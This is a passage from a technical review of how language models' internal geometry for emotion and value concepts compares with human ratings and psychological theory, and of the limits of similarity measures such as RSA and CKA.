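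### The same task with different geometry

One might hope that two systems doing the same job would have to arrange their activations in the same way. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that this is false in a network simple enough to analyse completely. It multiplies the input by a matrix W₁ to get hidden activations, then multiplies those by W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, the changes

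W₁ → QW₁ and W₂ → W₂Q⁻¹

leave the output the same, because Q⁻¹ undoes Q. The hidden activations do change, and unless Q is a rotation or reflection, their similarities usually change too.

Braun and colleagues derived formulas for all the weights that solve a given task perfectly. In one task, the network had to learn where each item belongs in a hierarchy. They found a perfect solution in which the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the outline of an elephant. The similarity matrix of these activations was highly structured but did not show the hierarchy.

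Conversely, two networks can share W₁, and therefore every hidden similarity, but have different W₂ and produce different outputs. When the researchers let the networks' weights drift among the unconstrained solutions to their tasks, RSA scores went up and down unpredictably, whether the networks computed the same function or different ones.

There is an important exception. If a network keeps its hidden activations and output weights as small as the task permits, its similarity matrix is unique. In the hierarchy task this matrix did show the hierarchy. These solutions are also the best at withstanding small random changes to the weights, as a network with one weight in each layer illustrates. Suppose w₁ × w₂ must equal 1. If each weight has random noise with variance σ², the expected squared error for an input of 1 is

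(w₁² + w₂²)σ² + σ⁴

With both weights equal to 1, the bracket is 2. With weights of 10 and 0.1, it is about 100, so when the noise is small, the error is roughly fifty times larger. Neither noise in the inputs nor the need to do well on new examples favours the compact solutions in this way.

This may be why real networks so often end up alike. Braun and colleagues consider their results compatible with the view that ordinary training tends to produce economical solutions, although their proofs don't assume any particular training method. They couldn't describe every solution for nonlinear networks, but they showed that the same freedom exists there. In a network that recognized handwritten digits, they rearranged the activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted digit for any training image.

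*Contravariance Theory* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about CKA. It proves that networks computing the same function can have a raw CKA approaching zero, because the score is sensitive to uneven scaling and to duplicated or redundant features. Once the comparison removes these differences, networks that match exactly in the paper's weaker sense also have a perfect CKA. In its title, the paper attributes strong alignment to "minimal solutions to hard tasks". Both results suggest that shared geometry depends on both the task and how minimal the solution is.

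Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth allow much less freedom and still get different matrices. In their simplest example, four neurons encode a direction on a circle, with preferred directions spaced 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response falls as the direction moves away from its preferred direction and is zero for the opposite half of the circle.

If the test directions and the neurons' preferred directions are both north, east, south and west, each test direction activates one neuron and the similarity of north and east is 0. If all the preferred directions are turned by 45 degrees, north activates two neurons at 0.71 each and shares one of them with east, so their similarity is 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. For a turn of φ between 0 and 90 degrees, the similarity is sin φ cos φ. The direction can be read off perfectly in every case, provided the readout turns with the neurons, so the similarity can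 take any value from 0 to 0.5 without making the code better or worse.

They also trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated copies of a handwritten character. Again, the further apart two networks' offsets were, the lower their CKA, with a correlation of −0.91. The offset had no clear relation to how accurately a network reproduced the images.

Psychologists place both emotions and values on circles, so this problem could affect the claims about language models, but it is probably small. With n neurons that each cover half the circle, where n is a multiple of 4, the similarity varies by at most (2/n) tan(π/n), which is 0.5 for four neurons but only about 0.025 for 16. The variation can remain large if each neuron covers a narrower range, or if training leaves only a few functionally distinct neurons. But the argument also applies only if the task treats every point on the circle alike,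 as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth stress. An assistant's task lacks that symmetry because it has to respond differently to a frightened user and a joyful one.

A model whose emotion map scores low on similarity to the human one could still carry the same information about emotions, arranged differently.

### Simple features take up most of the space

Two systems can also have a high similarity score while computing different things, because similarity matrices mostly reflect whatever makes the activations vary most. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on lists of 32 ones and zeros. For each list, the network had to report the value of a particular entry, which was easy, and whether the sum of four other entries was odd or even, which was hard. It learned to give both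 answers perfectly on lists it had not seen, and both mattered equally to its output.

In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. This is partly because networks learn easy features first. Training the network on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap also exists because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads its effects over more directions.

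A model could encode the valence and arousal of the four emotions perfectly but give valence ten times as much variance. If arousal is +1 or −1, valence is then about +3.16 or −3.16. Two emotions that differ only in arousal have a squared distance of 4, two that differ only in valence have 40, and two that differ in both have 44. These distances correlate at more than 0.99 with a matrix based on valence alone and at −0.42 with one based on arousal alone. If valence and arousal had equal variance, both correlations would be 0.5. A readout could recover arousal perfectly in either case. So a model whose map matches people on valence but hardly at all on arousal may still represent arousal and use it.

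*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in trained networks. A network trained on both the easy and the hard task looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task, and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Networks trained on several hard tasks looked less similar to one another than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs.

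That last result complicates the use of the noise ceiling, which estimates the best possible score from agreement between people. A network that could not do the hard tasks was more similar to the networks that could than those networks were to each other, so by the usual standard it would have reached the ceiling. If people also encode the subtler parts of a concept differently from one another, a model could agree with the average person as well as other people do and still lack those parts.

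Lampinen and colleagues take homomorphic encryption as the extreme case. It lets a computer perform calculations on encrypted data without decrypting them, so a system can use information that is practically invisible in its internal states. Real networks are unlikely to compute this way, since such calculations are very slow. Lampinen and colleagues also do not think the bias makes representational analysis useless, because the easy features do influence the networks' behaviour, and networks that share them are similar in that respect. But researchers can go wrong if they treat the features that are easiest to find as the whole system.

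### Adjusting the model to fit

If a model has the right features in the wrong proportions, the proportions can be adjusted. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, adjusted them in nine image-recognition networks. They compared the networks with brain scans from 24 people who had viewed 62 images, and tested the adjusted networks on images and people not used to make the adjustment. Training the networks to recognize objects increased the variance they explained by 57%, and adjusting the proportions of their features improved the match by a further 124%. After the adjustment, all nine networks matched the brain scans about equally well.

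This kind of fitting has a drawback, as Avitan and Golan's test showed. They fitted each of their 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments before generating artificial answers from it. How often they could then identify the model that had generated the answers depended heavily on the amount of data.

With a few thousand artificial judgments, they identified it less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With 100,000, a more typical size for an experiment, they were still right less than 50% of the time, and even with 4.2 million they did not reach 80%. Adding ten more models lowered the best result to about 70%. The errors were also systematic. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly came out as the best match for data that other models had generated.

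This was partly because fitting moved all the models' geometries towards the human one, which made the models harder to tell apart. Less flexible fitting made the right model easier to identify but predicted people's real answers less well. Most emotion and value studies compare geometries without fitting, which penalizes models that have the right features in unusual proportions.

### What a match does guarantee

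These results might suggest that similarity matrices mean very little, but they do constrain what another part of a system could learn from the activations. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show this for CKA. Give each item a target number, such as 1 for pleasant emotions and −1 for unpleasant ones, and call the list of targets z. Let X be the table of centred activations, with one row per item. A linear readout multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If it aims to agree with the targets while keeping its weights small, the best weights are proportional to Xᵀz, which makes its output proportional to

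XXᵀz = Kz

where K is the table of dot products between items. The individual neurons have dropped out of the formula. Two systems with the same K will therefore give the same output for every possible set of targets. If K and L are the tables for two systems, the average agreement between their readouts over random, uncorrelated targets is proportional to Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ. This is the top line of the formula for CKA, and the bottom line only puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

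CKA measures how similar the linear readouts from two systems would be, averaged over many tasks. This gives the score a practical meaning, but the average can hide differences. It includes arbitrary groupings of the items as well as meaningful ones, and the directions with the most variance contribute the most to it. Two systems could therefore have a high CKA and disagree completely about one weakly represented distinction. Harvey and colleagues also note that the link to function depends on the premise that what is linearly readable in a system is a fair guide to what the system does with it.

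*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) goes further and derives functional similarity from representational similarity. It counts two networks as representationally similar if transformations from some permitted family, such as rotations, can reconstruct each network's activations exactly from the other's. It counts two networks as functionally similar for a task if neither set of activations gives a permitted predictor any useful information that the other lacks.

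Representational similarity provably implies functional similarity for every task whose answer depends only on the input, under two conditions. The same input must always produce the same activations, and applying two permitted transformations in a row must also be permitted. The implication holds because if we can convert the first network's activations into the second's, we can read from the first anything we can read from the second, by converting and then reading. Functional similarity does not imply representational similarity, because two networks can keep the same information about a task but different information about everything else.

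Almudévar and Ortega compared layers of 58 vision models in 12,459 combinations. As reconstruction of one layer from another approached its maximum, functional similarity became practically certain. But functional similarity was often high even when reconstruction was poor. In a subset of simpler networks, CKA and RSA followed the reconstruction measure closely, with R² values of 0.94 and 0.91. Almudévar and Ortega still treat CKA and RSA as proxies rather than strict estimates, and they did not test language models.

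This seems to contradict the finding that networks with identical hidden similarities can compute different functions only because the researchers mean different things by "function". Braun and colleagues mean what a network actually outputs, while Almudévar and Ortega mean what a suitable readout could get from the activations. Two networks with the same hidden layer but different output weights are functionally similar in Almudévar and Ortega's sense, because the same information is available in both, but not in Braun and colleagues' sense, because the networks use that information differently.

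The remaining results are also consistent with the proof. The elephant network and the rotated ring codes can have different geometries and still keep all the information their tasks require, because representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. The networks that mastered a hard feature but looked as if they had learned only an easy one had similar activations that were not interchangeable, and a high correlation does not meet the proof's condition of exact reconstruction.

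For emotions and values, the human data are usually a table of ratings, with no activations to reconstruct and no later stage of processing to compare. A close match between a model and that table is good evidence that the model contains the main distinctions in people's ratings and that they are fairly easy to read out. It is weaker evidence about distinctions that contribute little to the ratings, and no evidence about which neurons carry any of these distinctions. Testing whether later layers use this information requires interventions such as steering.

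## The evidence on emotion concepts

The April 2026 Anthropic study by Sofroniew and colleagues is the reference point for claims about emotion geometry. Later studies have repeated it on open models, changed who writes the texts, or replaced the method. Most compare the model with human ratings of how pleasant and intense each emotion is, though they use different sets of ratings.

### From Claude to Gemma

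In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first principal component of the 171 emotion vectors accounts for about a quarter of their variance. It runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and it correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence. The second component accounts for about 15%, separates serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones, and correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. The ratings come from a 1977 study by Russell and Mehrabian, in which 300 people rated 151 emotion terms, 45 of which are among the 171 used for Claude. The researchers also sorted the vectors into ten clusters, which grouped similar emotions together, such as sadness with grief and anger with hostility.

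The researchers write that they "do not regard these findings as particularly surprising", and they expect that a simple embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might give a similar picture. They treat the geometry as a sanity check on the vectors. If joy had turned up next to grief, they would have had reason to distrust the extraction, but a sensible arrangement mostly shows that the extraction worked.

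The evidence that the vectors respond to meaning is better. One test varied only the number in a user's message about taking some amount of Tylenol for back pain. The emotion vectors' activity shifted as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, which is hard to explain by vocabulary. But the test measured what individual vectors respond to, and a model could represent an overdose as frightening however its 171 vectors were arranged.

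Hollowell repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. The correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. The two axes were distinct: the first component had almost no correlation with arousal (−0.13), and the second had almost none with valence (−0.02). With only 45 rated words, the gap between 0.72 and Claude's 0.81 could easily be sampling variation. Hollowell also noticed that Claude's most pleasant emotions form a separate cluster in the published plot, which would raise a straight-line correlation even if both models put the emotions in much the same order.

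*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extended the test to six Gemma 2 models, the base and instruction-tuned versions at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Valence correlations ran from 0.71 to 0.78 and arousal correlations from 0.36 to 0.67. Instruction tuning raised the valence correlation by about 0.06 on average and lowered the arousal correlation by about 0.08. Both changes are well below 0.15, which Hollowell had set in advance as the smallest difference that would count. In this family, then, the arrangement of emotion concepts comes from learning to predict text, and instruction tuning changes it little.

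### What the words alone can produce

Hollowell also tested the Anthropic researchers' guess about simple embeddings. The test applies the usual averaging, subtraction and cleaning to the static embeddings of the tokens in the same 205,200 stories, without running the model. The result therefore cannot depend on word order or context. A story in which someone stops crying and starts laughing gives the same vector as one in which someone stops laughing and starts crying.

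Across the six models, these vectors correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48 to 0.51. Their correlations with arousal ratings were 0.12 to 0.18, and none differed significantly from zero.

In the 27B base model, the static vectors account for about 23% of the variation in valence ratings, and the vectors from two-thirds of the way through the network account for about 52%. Attributing the difference to the network's processing of context assumes that the later axis is the static one carried forward and improved. The later axis could instead be a different direction that happens to track the same ratings, and Hollowell did not test which it is.

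The static vectors are also learned, because training produced the embedding table. A valence axis in them therefore reflects what the model learned about individual words from the contexts they appear in. The human data are also ratings of individual words, so a match between the two is real, but it is a match between word meanings and doesn't require the model to understand what is happening in a story. The match also depends on the cleaning step. Without that step, the static valence correlation was between 0.03 and 0.07 in the four smaller models and about 0.38 in the two largest.

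Much of the rest of the map is also in the static embeddings. In the 27B base model, the static vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.99 at the layer used for the main analysis. The table of similarities among all 171 static vectors has a similarity of 0.88 to the table from that layer. The tables from the network's first twelve layers are about as similar to it.

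Arousal is the exception, rising from 0.18 to 0.67 in the same model. Hollowell concludes that the network has to build arousal. This fits older work by Hollis and Westbury, cited by Hollowell, which found valence but not arousal among the main components of static word vectors. So arousal is the weaker match but the better evidence that the model's processing of context brings its concept geometry closer to the human one.

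### One author and many readers

The six Gemma models' tables of emotion similarities match one another at 0.99 or higher. Hollowell also used four-fifths of the emotions to fit a rotation and a single change of scale from one model's vectors to another's, then checked where this mapping sent the rest. Across 15 pairs of models and 171 emotions each, the nearest vector in the target model belonged to the wrong emotion only once.

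Every model was given the same stories, all written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the agreement between models may not mean that independent systems converged on one structure. To see how much the stories alone could explain, Hollowell split the 100 topics in half and represented each emotion by the words in its stories. Matching emotions across the halves by vocabulary, without a language model, identified the right emotion out of 171 about 88% of the time. Removing the names of the emotions made no difference. Claude evidently uses a distinctive vocabulary for each emotion, so any system that registers which words are present would give that emotion a stable position in its representations. The rotations between models also worked perfectly on the static embeddings.

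Training on a shared corpus makes models agree more with each other, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence that they match people. The Gemma 2 models share a tokenizer and training data, and the two smaller ones learned from a larger model's outputs, so their six results are closer to one observation than to six independent ones. Hollowell interprets the geometry as "substantially inherited from lexicon and corpus".

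*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found that five models with different architectures arrange 21 emotions in closely similar ways. It considers several explanations, including that predicting text leads any model to this arrangement and that the arrangement reflects how human language expresses emotion. The paper acknowledges that its data cannot distinguish between them. Agreement also depends on researchers using the same procedure. According to Hollowell, the paper shows that differences in implementation can reduce the correlation between studies to 0.02 or 0.03.

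*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* tested Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on stories written by each of the two models. At the best layer, the valence correlation was between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations of writer and reader, so the valence axis does not depend on Claude writing or reading the stories.

Hollowell tried another check, on text from outside the stories. In 723 documents from public collections, emotion vectors that point in similar directions tended to respond to the same tokens, and the table of these shared responses correlated at 0.91 with the table of cosines. Much of this follows from arithmetic. A vector's response to a token is its dot product with the activation a, so two vectors u and v that nearly coincide must respond alike to any text whatever. If activations varied equally in every direction, then

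corr(a · u, a · v) = cos(u, v)

would hold exactly, even for vectors that stood for nothing. A high correlation here is weak evidence that the geometry would survive a change of corpus. For that, researchers need to extract new vectors from text by other authors.

### Text by people

Several groups have used GoEmotions, a collection of about 58,000 Reddit comments that readers labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* subtracts the average activation for neutral comments from the average for each emotion. In Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the first principal component of these differences correlated with valence at up to 0.89, and no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54.

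The researchers asked the model to score each emotion word, then looked for the combination of components that best reproduced those scores. This gave 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. Both figures measure agreement with the model's own ratings, not with human ratings. When the researchers used human ratings as the target, the arousal figure rose to 0.95.

The method inflates these correlations because it chooses the axes to fit the ratings. An ordinary regression on ten components, fitted to random numbers for 27 emotions, would be expected to explain 10/26 of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. The paper's regression includes a penalty that reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Results on other items are better evidence, and when the researchers applied the axes to 44,728 single words, the correlations with human ratings fell to the 0.71 and 0.23 already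 mentioned. Part of that fall may be because a word on its own gives little sign of how intense a situation is.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used the same comments but compared the model with human ratings throughout. They asked the model to name the emotion in each comment, then trained a classifier for every pair of emotions to distinguish the model's activations for one from those for the other. The better the classifier performed, the greater the distance they assigned to that pair. They used these distances to place the emotions on a two-dimensional map, rotated and scaled it to fit the human valence and arousal ratings for up to 17 emotions, and tested the fit by shuffling the labels 2,000 times. The match was significant in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

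The design is good in that people wrote the comments and rated the words, and the shuffling test suits the data. However, Choi and Weber kept only the comments that each model labelled correctly, about 19% for Gemma and 14% for Mistral, and these may well have the most stereotyped wording. Asking for the emotion's name could also lead the model to prepare that word while it reads, in which case the map would partly show how the answers are arranged.

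Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, directly compared synthetic and human-written text. Their synthetic text consists of neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions. Their human-written text comes from eight datasets and includes tweets, news headlines, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. For each emotion, they measured the cosine similarity between its average activation in the synthetic text and in the human-written text. The average similarity ranged from 0.83 to 0.94, depending on the model and language, and was about as high in other languages as in English.

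The distances held up less well. Reichman and colleagues used a measure called stress,

stress = Σ (D − D′)² / Σ D²

where D and D′ are the corresponding distances in the two spaces. It is zero if nothing changes. For English text, the base version of Llama 3.1-8B scored 0.15, which is what one would get if every distance were wrong by about 39%. The base version of another open model, OLMo 2, scored about 0.6, equivalent to an error of 77% in every distance. They conclude that their results concern the directions of the emotions and not the exact distances. That is an important concession, because RSA works on distances.

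A high cosine also needs a baseline. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compared activations for passages with emotional keywords to activations for clinical descriptions, both when the passages were about the same emotion and when they were about different ones. In three of four models, the two average similarities were nearly the same, for example 0.940 and 0.938 in the smallest. Only the instruction-tuned Llama-8B showed a clear difference, 0.887 against 0.780. The paper treats this result as exploratory because it used only four passages per domain. Still, the result shows that raw activations for quite different emotions can have a cosine above 0.9, and wording might affect the geometry more than emotion does.

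### Words in English and Chinese

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took words that people associate with each of 26 emotions, in English and in Chinese, and recorded which sparse-autoencoder features those words activated in a Gemma and a Llama model. For each language, the features for all 26 emotions together formed an "emotion space".

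They then tried to predict human ratings of 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words. The features common to both languages' emotion spaces predicted the ratings about as well as all the features together, and better than features that belonged to neither space. A predictor trained on one language also worked on the other, though less accurately. Valence was easier to predict than arousal in every case. This is good evidence that the models encode the pleasantness of English and Chinese words partly with the same features.

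The predictor could combine thousands of features in whatever way worked, so it would find information about valence wherever the model kept it. Its success is therefore not evidence that the features have a human arrangement. Wu and colleagues do present a three-dimensional map whose axes correlate with valence and arousal, but the algorithm that drew it used the emotion labels as a guide. If the algorithm groups words by emotion, and words for the same emotion have similar valence, the map is likely to show a valence gradient even if the one in the model's own geometry is weaker.

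### Arousal changes with the method

The table gives the correlations that single components reached. The figures for the last two studies come from whichever layer did best.

| Source | Models | Who wrote the texts | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Six Gemma 2 models | Claude | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.36 to 0.67 |
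| Hollowell, static embeddings only | The same six | Claude | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B | The same two models | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.17 to 0.45 |
| *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* | Llama 3.1-8B | Reddit users | 0.89, with the model's own ratings | 0.54, with the model's own ratings |

The valence figures are similar everywhere except in the static embeddings, but the arousal figures vary widely, partly because of the stories used. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, both models reached arousal correlations above 0.40 on the stories that Gemma wrote and no higher than 0.21 on those that Apertus wrote. Gemma's stories may contain more high-arousal details, such as racing hearts and slammed doors, but the researchers have not checked this.

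The results also depend on which emotions are included. When Hollowell recalculated the components using only the 45 rated emotions, arousal moved from the second component to the third in all six Gemma models. These two components explain nearly equal variance on that list, so a small change can swap them. Hollowell also tried random sets of 27 emotions, the number in GoEmotions. Arousal was no longer the second component in two-thirds of those sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. This dependence on the list largely resolves the apparent conflict with *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, which found no single component for arousal.

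Results can differ even between neighbouring layers. In the smallest base model, the arousal correlation is 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. Hollowell's main figure comes from two-thirds of the way through the model's 26 layers, which is 17.33, so which of the two correlations it reported depended on rounding. In the 27B base model, the correlation changes sign several times before settling at layer 27 of 46.

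The models may still represent arousal. A combination of several components in the 27B base model matches human arousal ratings at 0.89, although fitting the combination to the ratings inflates that figure. The information seems to be spread over several directions, none of which reliably ranks second. Some of the weakness may also come from the human ratings. Wu and colleagues cite earlier findings that perceptions of arousal vary more across people and languages than perceptions of valence do, which would lower the best score any model could reach.

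Valence can also disappear from the first component. With stories by Apertus, the first component in Gemma-4-E4B correlates strongly with valence at layer 16, but the correlation is close to zero by layer 18. The overall geometry barely changes over this range, with a CKA of at least 0.73 between any two layers. The model probably still encodes valence, but something else has become the largest axis. A researcher who looked only at layer 18 would have concluded that the model does not organize emotions by valence.

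### How much two axes can test

Valence and arousal barely separate fear from anger or disgust from panic, so even a perfect match on both scales would leave most of a person's emotional vocabulary untested. In the six Gemma models, the first two components together account for only 40% to 45% of the variance among the emotion vectors, which leaves more than half outside the two axes that researchers have compared with people. That share is larger in the 27B models than in the 2B ones because the emotion vectors in the larger models spread over more directions.

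Psychologists also disagree about whether valence and arousal are the right axes. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* explains that Russell's tradition uses them to describe *core affect*, a continuous background state. On this view, core affect becomes an emotion when a person attributes it to a cause and gives it a name from their culture. For example, a pleasant, highly aroused state becomes surprise or excitement when the person attributes it to an unexpected gift. A model that matched people on both axes would therefore match them only on core affect, which is one ingredient of emotion.

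Others doubt that two axes are enough even to describe experience. Hollowell cites Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion and a 2017 study by Cowen and Keltner, which found 27 distinct categories in people's reports of their feelings, joined by continuous gradients. Russell and Mehrabian's own ratings included a third dimension, *dominance*, or how much in control a person feels, which helps separate anger from fear. Neither Sofroniew and colleagues nor Hollowell tested dominance, though the ratings for it were in the same source.

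Reichman and colleagues looked beyond two axes. They interpret their first component as valence, the second as dominance, the third as a tendency to approach or avoid, and only the fourth as arousal. This could mean that researchers have usually tested the wrong component for arousal. But Reichman and colleagues named the components from where a handful of emotions fell, without correlating the components with human ratings. Their proposed dominance axis has fear and sadness at one end and happiness and surprise at the other, so it could almost as easily be a second valence axis. Human dominance ratings exist for nearly all of the 171 emotions, so the dominance interpretation would be easy to test properly.

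The circle is a more specific prediction than the two axes, because it requires emotions to lie around the edge and leave the middle empty. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* reports such a circle in three models. It divides the average distance of the emotions from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances, which gives scores of 4.08, 3.13 and 2.76. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8, so only the highest score gives much support for a ring.

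Choi and Weber used comments from the same collection and found a V shape, with neutral at the bottom and pleasant and unpleasant emotions rising along the two arms. They note that psychologists have increasingly adopted this shape because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant states both tend to be intense. A V and a circle can each correlate well with valence and arousal ratings. The two shapes differ on whether many emotions are calm but strongly pleasant or unpleasant, and the usual correlations do not settle that question.

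Choi and Weber also estimated how many dimensions the emotions occupy. Their measure, the *participation ratio*, is 1 if a single direction carries all the variance and k if k directions share it equally. It was about 17 for Gemma-2-9B, but the highest possible value was 19 because the analysis included 20 emotions. Their definition of distance pushes the ratio towards that limit. When a classifier can separate almost every pair of emotions nearly perfectly, all the distances are about equal, and equally spaced points need as many dimensions as possible. The result is therefore weaker support than it seems for psychologists who argue for more than two axes. Hollowell's participation ratio for 171 emotions, calculated from the vectors themselves, was only 7 to 8.

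Evidence about finer distinctions is scarcer. The nearest neighbours in Gemma 2 27B are sensible, with "compassionate" closest to "empathetic" and "joyful" closest to "happy". Across the six models, between 71% and 76% of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours belong to the same cluster. But the clusters come from the same vectors, so these percentages show that the clusters are compact, not that people would group the emotions the same way. The cluster boundaries also shift noticeably when the algorithm starts from a different random point. Joy, anger and fear are the most stable clusters and match Claude's clusters best.

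Some of the fine distinctions disappear on ordinary text. Hollowell took 16 vectors for kinds of fear and collected the 20 passages that activated each most strongly. Across these 320 passages, activation peaked at only 72 different places, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20. Hollowell writes that the family behaves like "a single racing-heart detector". People may also find some of these words nearly interchangeable, but valence and arousal ratings can't show whether they would merge the same ones. Testing that would require human judgments of how similar the emotions are to one another. The comparison of Gemini with people on emotional videos used detailed ratings of that kind and found a much better match for broad categories than for individual items.

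### The claims that survive

The best-supported finding is that pleasantness is a major axis in how language models arrange emotions. It appears in models from several developers, with and without instruction tuning, and in text written by people and by models. Much of it reflects vocabulary patterns the models have absorbed, which makes the finding more secure but less surprising. Fair evidence also suggests that processing context improves the match with human concepts, since both correlations were higher deep in the network than in the static embeddings in all six Gemma models.

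The evidence supports a weaker claim about arousal. Researchers can recover it from models' representations, but whether it appears as the second axis depends on the word list, the layer and the author of the stories. The published results do not establish that emotions form a circle inside these models, that the distances between them are stable across kinds of text, that the relative sizes of differences such as that between fear and anger match those in people, or that models reached the arrangement independently. The claim that the geometry is "consistent with human psychological studies" is fair if it means that the main axis is the one psychologists would expect. A comparison of 45 words on two scales falls well short of showing that the model arranges emotions as people do.

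## The evidence on values and moral concepts

Studies of emotion mostly compare models with human ratings, but studies of values and morals usually compare them with a psychological theory. None of the studies below compares a model's concept geometry with a full table of human similarity judgments. The matches they report are also weaker than those for valence and depend far more on how the researchers extracted the vectors.

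### One model, eight value maps

Abootorabi and colleagues used seven of other researchers' steering methods to make vectors for 20 values in Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba. As a baseline, they also averaged the model's raw activations for each value. The table gives each map's rank correlation with the evenly spaced Schwartz circle. It also includes results for the instruction-tuned version of the same model and the base version of Llama 3.1-8B.

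| Method | How it makes the vector | Qwen, base | Qwen, instruction-tuned | Llama, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Mean difference between sparse-autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| CAA | Mean difference between activations | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| SphericalSteer | Rotation towards the mean-difference direction | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| ODESteer | Path through activation space set by a classifier | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
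| Raw activations | Average activation with nothing subtracted | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| BiPO | Optimized until the model prefers value-expressing answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| OPT | Optimized to make value-expressing answers likely | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| COLD-Steer | Estimated effect of one training step towards those answers | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

The first four methods compare the model's activations on two answers to the same question, one expressing the value and one neutral. The last three look for a change in activations that makes the value-expressing answer more likely. They can return any direction that does this, whether or not the model ordinarily uses it to represent the value. This probably explains their low scores, which are therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a human-like arrangement of values. The results do show that a vector can steer Qwen towards a value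 nearly as well as vectors from the first four methods and still have no recognizable relation to the vectors for neighbouring values.

The top scores in the table come from related methods, so they are not fully independent. SphericalSteer rotates activations towards the direction that CAA finds, and SAS takes the same kind of mean difference as CAA, but after converting the activations into sparse-autoencoder features. The best method also depends on the model, with SAS ahead on Qwen and CAA ahead on Llama.

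### How much of a circle a score of 0.51 requires

A map can reach a rank correlation of 0.51 with a circle without being circular. Suppose a model only put the members of each of the six families of values together, such as the kinds of universalism, and treated all other pairs as equally unrelated. When a map has only two levels of similarity like this, its rank correlation with the circle is

r = (M₁ − M₀) √(p(1 − p)) / s

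where p is the share of pairs that the map counts as similar, M₁ and M₀ are the average ranks that the circle gives to those pairs and to the rest, and s is the standard deviation of the circle's ranks, about 54.6. Eleven of the 190 pairs lie within a family. Their average rank is 173, against 91 for the others, which gives a correlation of about 0.35.

A model that only divided the values into two groups would score even higher. If one group contains the ten values from self-direction to security and the other contains the ten from tradition to universalism, 90 pairs fall within a group. Those pairs have an average rank of 127, against 67 for the rest, and the correlation is about 0.55, which is higher than any score in the study.

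The real maps probably have more structure than a split into two camps. In a two-dimensional plot by Abootorabi and colleagues, the SAS vectors for Qwen are fairly close to the theoretical arrangement. But the correlation alone can't show how much more structure there is. A simple check would be to calculate the correlation separately within each half of the circle, where a split between the two camps couldn't contribute to it.

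### Arguments that express several values

Most of the texts used to build these vectors come from Touché, where annotators could give one argument several value labels. Abootorabi and colleagues got about 25,500 examples from at most 9,324 arguments, so the average argument appears under at least 2.7 values. This overlap alone could produce much of the human-like pattern.

Suppose the model represents two values as unrelated, with perpendicular directions a and b of length 1. If half of the arguments for each value also express the other, the mean-difference vectors will be roughly a + 0.5b and b + 0.5a. Their dot product is 1 and each has a squared length of 1.25, so their cosine is 0.8. The two values would look closely related because they appear in the same arguments. This overlap reflects how people wrote and labelled the arguments, but any system that could tell the arguments apart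 by topic would reproduce it.

Abootorabi and colleagues tested for this with a new set of arguments, choosing ones with a single label where they could. Some values had too few, and only about half of the new set had one label. On Qwen, the SAS score fell from 0.51 to 0.31 and the CAA score from 0.46 to 0.32. On Llama, CAA fell less, from 0.50 to 0.43. The researchers note that the score for raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12 on Qwen, and suggest that part of the drop reflects the different mix of arguments. But arguments with several labels would inflate the raw activation score too, so we would expect it to fall if they were the cause. The scores might fall further if every argument had a single label.

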